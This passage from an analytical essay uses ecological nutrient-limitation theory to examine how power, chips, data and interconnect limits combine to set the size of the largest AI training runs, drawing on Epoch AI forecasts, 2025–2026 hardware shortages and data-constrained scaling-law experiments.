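A developer that spreads a run over several sites needs both power and fast links, so the lower of those two ceilings applies. But the developer can also keep the run at one site, so Epoch AI takes whichever option allows the larger run. Suppose a single site allows 1 × 10^29 FLOP, the power at several sites allows 3 × 10^29, and the links allow only 0.5 × 10^29. The minimum of the three figures is 0.5 × 10^29, but Epoch AI's formula gives 1 × 10^29, because a run at a single site doesn't need the links.

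The model also allows for shortages that tend to occur together. Epoch AI gave growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production a correlation of 0.5, reasoning that investors who pay for one will also pay for the other. This raises the average forecast. For example, if two independent ceilings are each equally likely to be 1 or 3 (in units of 10^29 FLOP), both are 3 a quarter of the time, and the lower one averages 1.5. That average rises to 1.75 if the ceilings have a correlation of 0.5, and to 2 if they always move together.

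Another correlation seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasoned that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, which implies a negative correlation between run length and the growth of each supply, but the published table lists +0.5. If the model uses the positive figure, it combines scarce power with short runs and plentiful power with long ones, which makes the range of ceilings too wide.

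### Later estimates

In a later white paper, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They forecast demand and do not model the limits on supply in detail. The power draw of the largest runs has been growing 2.2-fold a year, and they expect it to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Growth may speed up partly because developers are reluctant to let runs get much longer, so they need more chips working at once.

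The white paper also describes more than 50 GW of US AI capacity as plausible by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 calculation. If one run still got 26% of the total, it would have 13 GW, enough for about 4 × 10^29 FLOP on the earlier assumptions.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. The report examines investment, data, chips and energy and finds no compelling reason for the trend to stop before 2030. However, its figure is an extrapolation, so it gives little indication of how much larger a run could be.

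Figures from 2026 allow a partial check of the original forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would have occupied all of them for six months. If the total keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate given by *AI in 2030*, it will reach about 450 million by the end of 2029. A 26% share of that would be about 116 million, close to the 100 million Epoch AI forecast in 2024.

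The 2024 calculation's power forecast already looks low, but this is partly offset by its assumption that a company will devote 80% of its capacity to one run, which looks too high. The forecast put the largest company at about 10 GW in 2030, but OpenAI, which had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The white paper reports that AI power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. At that split, a company with 12 GW would use about 4 GW for training, half the 8 GW that the 2024 calculation assumed for a single run.

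An online teaching calculator from Stanford University applies the law of the minimum more literally and names it after Liebig. AI computing in the calculator grows only as fast as the slowest-growing of chip production (45% a year by default), memory bandwidth (28%), energy (15%) and network capacity (35%). The default result is therefore 15% growth a year, with energy shown as the bottleneck.

Liebig's law, however, concerns amounts, so the slowest-growing input may still be plentiful. Suppose there is enough power for 10 units of computing and enough chips for 5. At the calculator's rates, chips remain the scarcer input for nearly three years, during which computing grows by 45% a year. Actual growth has been much faster. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year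 since 2024. The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that several inputs can partly limit a real system at once.

### Shortages in 2025 and 2026

The main shortage has changed several times in a few years. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, lists packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and processors and memory from 2026. Patel expects the machines that print the finest circuits to be the limit from 2028 to 2030. By his figures, chipmakers will have about 700 of these machines by 2030, and it takes 3.5 of them to make 1 GW of AI chips, so they could support at most 200 GW.

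There is good evidence for the memory shortage. Epoch AI reports that four American chip designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. It also reports that all three major suppliers are effectively sold out and that the shortage should last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean supplier SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

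Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four designers bought over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of advanced processors. These shares alone would be less convincing evidence of a shortage, because hardly anyone else buys this kind of memory and AI companies would use most of it even in a glut. The shares are more useful for showing where there is slack. AI companies can outbid phone makers for processor capacity, but packaging and memory have few other buyers to outbid. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* points out that packaging can hold up deliveries even when processors are available.

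Power and buildings are scarce mainly because they take so long to provide. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre usually takes one to three years to build. xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. A site that already has permits and a large grid connection is therefore valuable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using five sites from several developers at once, which lets it add capacity sooner than waiting for one developer to prepare them all.

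Whether money is also scarce is disputed. The same article concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders put up nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. But most of the loans depended on support from larger firms. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which the chip company Broadcom guarantees, but wanted 8.5% on a smaller part without a guarantee.

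The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in its report on a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing. Both accounts may be right about the companies they cover, since the panel's companies may not have a supplier like Broadcom or Google backing each loan. The Anthropic case is also weaker evidence about a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP than about today's projects. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, so the 6 GW that Epoch AI expected such a run to need could cost $300 billion, six times what Anthropic's lenders provided.

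In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying users were running into usage limits and outages. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

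### A country with ample energy and few chips

Chips are scarcer than power in China, which has abundant energy but limited access to advanced chips and the technology for making them because of American export controls. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts across four buildings. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

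Three of the buildings were operating, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is nevertheless one of the largest AI sites in China. By August 2026 it had received about 11% of all chips of Huawei's main type sold by the end of March.

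Huawei's chips also do less computing with the same electricity. If the three working buildings have three quarters of the site's power, Horinger gets about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 900 at OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Abundant energy makes this inefficiency less of a problem, but it does not relieve the shortage of chips.

The limiting input is changing within chip production too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. More memory would still help Huawei, but even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output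 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Limits on total computing and limits on one run

Most of the shortages of 2025 and 2026 limited the world's total AI computing, which is loosely connected to the size of the largest run. According to *AI in 2030*, a leading training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest run by taking chips from other work, even if the world total does not grow. Doing so reduces its revenue from serving customers and the number of experiments it can run.

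If the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, this room for growth will last about three to four years. By then, the run's share of capacity will have risen from 2.5% to the 26% that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Companies face a similar limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. If they keep quadrupling their computing each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could not grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling, AI investment would then have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

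Even when the world has plenty of computing, a single run faces other limits, such as the power available at its site. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. If runs also got 10 to 20% longer each year, the computing used by a run that filled the largest site could grow 3.6- to 3.9-fold a year, slightly less than the fourfold trend. Spreading the run over several sites would remove the single-site limit, and Google DeepMind has already trained models this way. But the sites would need fast enough links, and extra sites would not provide more training data or shorten the sequence of training steps.

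## What the nutrient evidence implies for those estimates

One nutrient can limit how fast a microbe population grows while another limits its final size. AI training has a similar distinction between the size of a run and the quality of the finished model. Epoch AI's ceilings concern size, measured in FLOP, but developers care more about quality, which also depends on how many parameters the model has and how much data it learns from. The law of the minimum describes the size of a run fairly well at any given moment but describes model quality poorly. The comparisons below between nutrients and training inputs, and the calculations that combine Epoch AI's ceilings, are the author's own inferences.

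### Power and chips at a given moment

Liebig's formula applies to chips and electricity if each chip needs a fixed amount of power. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which need about 170 megawatts including cooling, but gets only 136 megawatts. It can run 80,000 of them at full speed. More chips would not help, but another 1.7 megawatts would run another 1,000.

The power requirement is not quite fixed, because the operator can run all 100,000 chips a little slower instead of switching off 20,000. Chips generally use less energy per operation at lower speeds, so the site would then do somewhat more than 80% of its maximum computation. Extra chips can therefore help even where power is scarce, but only a little, because every chip draws some power just by being switched on.

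### Parameters and data as a factorial trial

Researchers usually measure the quality of a language model by its loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard formula as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The best-known fit dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the study behind the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They put α at 0.34, so doubling the parameters shrinks the term *A*/*N*^α by 21%.

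In this formula the loss falls when either input rises, which is independent co-limitation. But like the curved formulas for crops, it cannot produce any other pattern, so the evidence has to come from models given more of one input alone.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran something close to a factorial trial. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. Training could repeat the same text many times, and they retuned the training settings for each of the 20 combinations. The table gives the losses at the four corners of this grid, calculated from two formulas they fitted to all 20 results.

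| Formula | Small model, little data | Large model, little data | Small model, more data | Large model, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, refitted | 3.67 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 2.92 |
| Formula of Xu and colleagues | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 2.90 |

Under the newer formula, adding only parameters lowers the loss by 0.26, adding only data lowers it by the same amount, and adding both lowers it by 0.70. This is independent co-limitation with a synergistic response, and the measurements support it. With 100 million tokens, the loss was 3.62 for the smallest model and 3.34 for the largest, a difference of 0.28. The standard formula predicts a difference of 0.40 because it assumes that extra parameters help equally whether data are scarce or plentiful. Its typical error across the 20 results was 0.027, compared with 0.008 for the newer formula, which has the same number of constants.

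The newer formula also shows how far the results are from a strict minimum. Let *n*N be the number of skills that a model could learn if only its parameters limited it, and *n*D the number if only its data did. In the formula, the number it actually learns is

*n* = (*n*N^(−ρ) + *n*D^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

and the loss above *E* falls as a power of *n*. If ρ is very large, *n* is simply the smaller of the two numbers, as in Liebig's law. If ρ is 1, this is the reciprocal formula that fitted the French beans. When the two inputs are equally scarce, a model learns 100% of what either alone would allow under a strict minimum, and 50% when ρ is 1. Xu and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.80 for their own experiments, which gives 42%, and at 1.45 for a similar set of experiments from Stanford University, which gives 62%.

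So parameters and data combine about as smoothly as nitrogen and phosphorus did in the beans. The exact value of ρ is less certain. The two fits also give *E* values of 0.31 and 2.44, which suggests that the constants partly compensate for each other and would be unreliable far outside the tested range. That range is small, since 400 million tokens is about a millionth of the text on the public web.

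Some theorists still prefer a strict minimum. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives scaling laws in which the worse of two terms, one for parameters and one for data, sets the loss, and recovers the 2022 rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between the two. Adding the terms gives the same rule, because under either formula the best number of parameters grows in proportion to the computing raised to the power β/(α + β). The rule's success therefore cannot show which formula is right. The formulas can be distinguished only by looking at unbalanced models, which have too many or too few parameters for their data, and both inputs mattered in the unbalanced models of Xu and colleagues.

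Their result does not prove that every part of a model responds to both more parameters and more examples. The loss is an average over millions of words, and the model may predict some of them badly for lack of parameters and others for lack of examples, much as different patches of a field can lack different nutrients.

### Runs beyond the data ceiling

The power ceiling limits how many operations a developer can perform, but a developer can always perform more operations on the same data by enlarging the model or repeating the text. A training run can therefore go beyond the data ceiling, though returns fall past that point.

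Epoch AI acknowledges this in a note on undertraining, which means giving a model fewer tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. If the 2022 formula holds, developers could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 while the benefit of further scaling fell only tenfold. Epoch AI left undertraining out of its estimate for simplicity.

With the public web's 500 trillion tokens, the ceiling for text is 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, for a model with 25 trillion parameters. To use 2 × 10^29 FLOP on the same text, a developer could train a model with 67 trillion parameters, at 7.5 tokens per parameter. With the 2022 exponent, the larger model reduces the loss term for parameters by 28% and leaves the term for data unchanged. This departure from the rule is modest compared with a factor of 3,000. But the factor of 3,000 is probably too optimistic, because it relies on the formula that overestimated the gain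 from larger models in the experiments with little data.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how much can be gained by spending more computing on fixed data. They gave every model the same 200 million tokens. With standard settings, too many repetitions or too many parameters made the loss rise, because the models memorized the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorizing, to as much as 30 times its usual value. After this change, larger models did better throughout the tested range. With *N* in billions, the loss followed

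*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

By this formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of the floor of 3.43. Its training took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule would put the ceiling for 200 million tokens at 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The run used about a thousand times that much and still benefited from the extra compute. It did as well as the standard settings would with about twice as much data.

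Kim and colleagues did better still by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much data, and the researchers estimated that unlimited computing would raise that multiple to 5.17. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 1.6 times the text on the public web, so these methods could cover the gap if they worked equally well at that scale. The study cannot show that they would, because the largest dataset it used to train models from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens.

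Adding one input can also do harm, as it did in many of the pooled nutrient experiments. When Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens for a single pass, the loss was 4.87 for the smallest model and 5.30 for the largest. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the damage from repeating data grows faster than the number of repetitions and is worse for larger models and smaller datasets. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) includes such harm in its formula, where loss approaches its worst possible value as a model grows without limit on fixed data. The tuned models of Kim and colleagues showed no such rise in loss up to 1.4 billion parameters. Whether extra parameters help therefore depends on whether the developer adjusts the training to suit them, much as a plant's response to a nutrient can depend on whether the plant has had time to adjust.

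### Counterparts to the biological mechanisms

Plants can become co-limited by shifting effort towards whatever is scarce, and a developer can do the same with money. Suppose a developer has enough power for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29, the central figures in Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030, power infrastructure for a given amount of computing would cost 40% as much as the chips. If the developer gives up enough chips for 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the money will buy power for another 5 × 10^29. Power and chips will then each support a run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP, 3.5 times the original maximum.

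The calculation gives an upper bound because it assumes that the developer can exchange chips for power at a fixed price, while Epoch AI thinks a large expansion of power would take three to five years from the decision to build. The ecological parallel is still close. Gorban and colleagues, summarizing work on plants by Bloom, Chapin and Mooney, say that organisms can trade one resource for another at an "exchange rate". The corresponding rate in this calculation is the relative price of power and chips.

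Training for longer differs from these other adjustments because it doesn't shift resources from one input to another. A plant with a longer season similarly gets more light without shifting resources between roots and leaves. A run that lasts 10% longer can do 10% more computing with the same power. By Epoch AI's figures, a 5-gigawatt site could perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days and about 2 × 10^29 in a little over 300. The extra time also raises the ceilings set by chips and communication delays, but not the supply of data. Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year, because a developer that keeps training with old methods misses out on better ones.

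More efficient chips resemble phytoplankton that replace the phosphorus in their membranes, since both need less of a scarce input per unit of output. Lu separates the computing a model needs from the energy used to supply it and argues that AI can continue to scale only if efficiency keeps doubling. Epoch AI's forecast already includes much of this improvement. Compared with the Llama 3.1 run of 2024, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. A run 5,000 times as large would then need about 200 times as much power.

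The forecast also includes some substitution between these adjustments. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of −0.7 between run length and the rate at which chips improve, since developers have less reason to stop a run and restart it on new chips if those are hardly better. Raising the forecast for all these adjustments would therefore partly count them twice.

Using synthetic data is like a plant using nitrogen to make enzymes that free phosphorus. A developer uses the computing it has to obtain data it lacks. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing required assumes that the new model gets ten times as much computing as the model that writes its data. If the older model has *N* parameters, it uses 2*N* operations to write a token, or 20*N* if it reasons step by step to improve the quality. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and uses 19*N* operations to learn from the token. Writing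 the data with step-by-step reasoning therefore takes about as much computing as learning from it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites each document in the style of a Wikipedia article, and Xu and colleagues summarize the finding as lower loss with more rewritten text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared four earlier methods for teaching a model the contents of a set of documents. Performance levelled off for all four as synthetic text increased, even when a larger model wrote it. That task is much narrower than general training, but the result suggests that computing can replace data only up to a point.

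Patchy soil also has a counterpart in AI training, and this one makes the forecast too high. If one site has power for 4 units of computing and chips for 8, while another has power for 8 and chips for 4, together they can do 8 units, although the total power and total chips would each allow 12. Epoch AI calculates its ceiling for linked sites from national totals, so it misses such mismatches. They should be easier to fix than patchy soil, because a company can ship 4 units of chips from the first site to the second and get all 12.

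Species turnover describes the AI industry better than it describes a single run. American developers tend to be short of power and Chinese developers short of chips, so the world's total computing can respond to more of either, as a community of two species responds to either nutrient. A single run is more like a single plant because it has one developer and one set of sites. Even so, more of either input could increase the size of the world's largest run. If power limits the leading developer to a run of 2 units and chips limit its rival to 1.5, an extra unit of power raises the record to 3, while an extra unit of chips lets the rival set a record of 2.5.

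### The size of the possible errors

If power and chips limited a run jointly and smoothly, the largest run would be smaller than either ceiling. The reciprocal formula gives its size, for ceilings *a* and *b*, as

*C* = 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

With ceilings of 2 × 10^29 and 9 × 10^29, the result is 1.6 × 10^29. If both ceilings are 2 × 10^29, the result is 1 × 10^29, half of either ceiling. The table compares these results with the effect of moving money from chips to power and with the uncertainty in the original forecast. The last column converts each difference into time, assuming that the largest run grows fourfold a year. The row with four ceilings uses the geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for data and communication delays.

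| Assumption | Largest run, 10^29 FLOP | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum of power and chips | 2.0 | – |
| Smooth limitation by power and chips | 1.6 | 2 months later |
| Smooth limitation by all four ceilings | 1.5 | 2 months later |
| Smooth limitation, both ceilings at 2 | 1.0 | 6 months later |
| Money moves from chips to power | 7.0 | 11 months earlier |
| Epoch AI's 80% range for power at linked sites | 0.2–20 | 20 months either way |

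Smooth limitation matters little unless two ceilings are close together. Even then, the error from ignoring it is much smaller than the factor-of-100 range for power alone. The reciprocal formula is probably also too pessimistic for power and chips, because developers usually arrange them at the same time. The formula fits inputs that delay the work one after the other, as in the model where nutrients bind to an enzyme in a fixed order.

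Moving money could change the estimate more than joint limitation does, and in the opposite direction. A forecast made six years ahead leaves time to build power plants, so the estimate is more likely to be too low because of such adjustment than too high because of joint limitation. This judgement concerns only how the ceilings combine, and the ceilings themselves may still be wrong.

Checking ceilings one at a time is riskier when several of them are close to the target. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers each of Epoch AI's four constraints separately and finds that none should stop the trend before 2030. Separate checks are enough under a strict minimum, where only the tightest constraint limits the training run. Under the reciprocal formula, four inputs that each just allow the target would together allow only a quarter of it.

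### The value of relieving one shortage

The two ways of combining ceilings differ more in their implications for policy and investment than in their estimates of the largest run. With a power ceiling of 2 and a chip ceiling of 9, a strict minimum implies that 10% more power allows 10% more computing, while 10% more chips adds none. Under the reciprocal formula, the limitation coefficients that Held and colleagues defined for nutrients are 0.82 for power and 0.18 for chips. Doubling the power then increases the size of the largest run by 69%, compared with 100% under the strict minimum, and doubling the chips increases it by 10%, compared with no increase.

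If the developer can move money freely between chips and power, extra chips enlarge the run more than extra power does, even though power was the scarcer input at first. Starting from the balanced run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP, a gift of enough chips for another 1 × 10^29 FLOP lets the developer spend more on power, and the run grows by 0.71 × 10^29 FLOP. A gift of enough power for the same amount of computing adds only 0.29 × 10^29 FLOP, because power costs less than chips. Restricting chip exports to such a developer would therefore make its largest run smaller, although an analyst who looked only at the original ceilings would expect no effect.

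Uncertainty has a similar effect even if the law of the minimum holds exactly. Nobody knows which ceiling will be lowest in 2030, just as a farmer may not know which patches of a field lack phosphorus. Treating Epoch AI's ranges for power and chips as independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale gives about a one in four chance that chips will be scarcer than power, in which case extra chips would allow a larger run. The median of the lower ceiling is about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, below the central estimate for either input. Epoch AI assumed that supplies of power and chips tend to grow together, which would make both effects smaller.

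### How the limit depends on the time allowed

Over a few days, a developer has to work with the power and chips it has, so a strict minimum describes its situation well. Within months, it can extend the run or take chips from other work. Over several years, it can pay for power plants, and its suppliers can build factories.

Epoch AI expects power to run short first but thinks it may be easier to expand than chip production. The energy industry is less concentrated, and suppliers have added 100 gigawatts before. Chip factories need large investments and highly specialized workers, and AI already takes most of the advanced packaging. In ecological terms, power could be the proximate limit on the largest training run and chips the ultimate limit.

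Reports of current shortages can therefore mislead forecasters, just as bottle tests misled some ecologists. Carbon limited photosynthesis in bottles of water from Lake 227, but the lake could take carbon dioxide from the air. A memory shortage in 2026 is likewise weak evidence of one in 2030 if manufacturers have time to respond. But not every shortage will disappear. Some lakes cannot make up for lost nitrogen even over decades, and export controls could keep a country short of chips for as long as the controls last.

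### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could accept all these calculations and still argue that the nutrient evidence is irrelevant to them. Unlike AI developers, plants cannot contract for inputs or redesign them, and experiments on beans cannot measure how easily power replaces chips. Economists already study such questions directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much the usefulness of each depends on the others. The formula with ρ is standard in economics, where ρ measures this complementarity.

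The nutrient record is also varied enough to support almost any conclusion, from a strict minimum in the alga *Scenedesmus* to smooth co-limitation in beans. Harpole and colleagues point out that Liebig's law was meant for individual crop plants, not for communities. Many of the apparent violations of the law come from communities, but a training run is more like an individual plant.

Most of this criticism is right. The nutrient evidence cannot provide a value of ρ for power and chips, and the strongest evidence about parameters and data comes from training experiments that did not draw on ecology. But ecologists have learned to avoid some mistakes that are also easy to make with scaling laws and supply forecasts. They learned that a process can need every input without responding only to the scarcest one, and that a synergistic response does not rule out a strict minimum. They also learned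 that when a smooth formula is fitted to data, the co-limitation it shows can come from the formula itself.

Gorban and colleagues defend the law of the minimum as a starting point for a model, which should first include the factors most likely to be limiting and add others only when there is sufficient reason. By that standard, the lowest ceiling is a reasonable first estimate of the largest run in FLOP, because the correction for joint limitation is small compared with the uncertainty about power. There is already sufficient reason to treat data differently, because developers can train beyond the data ceiling and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure how much they gain from it.
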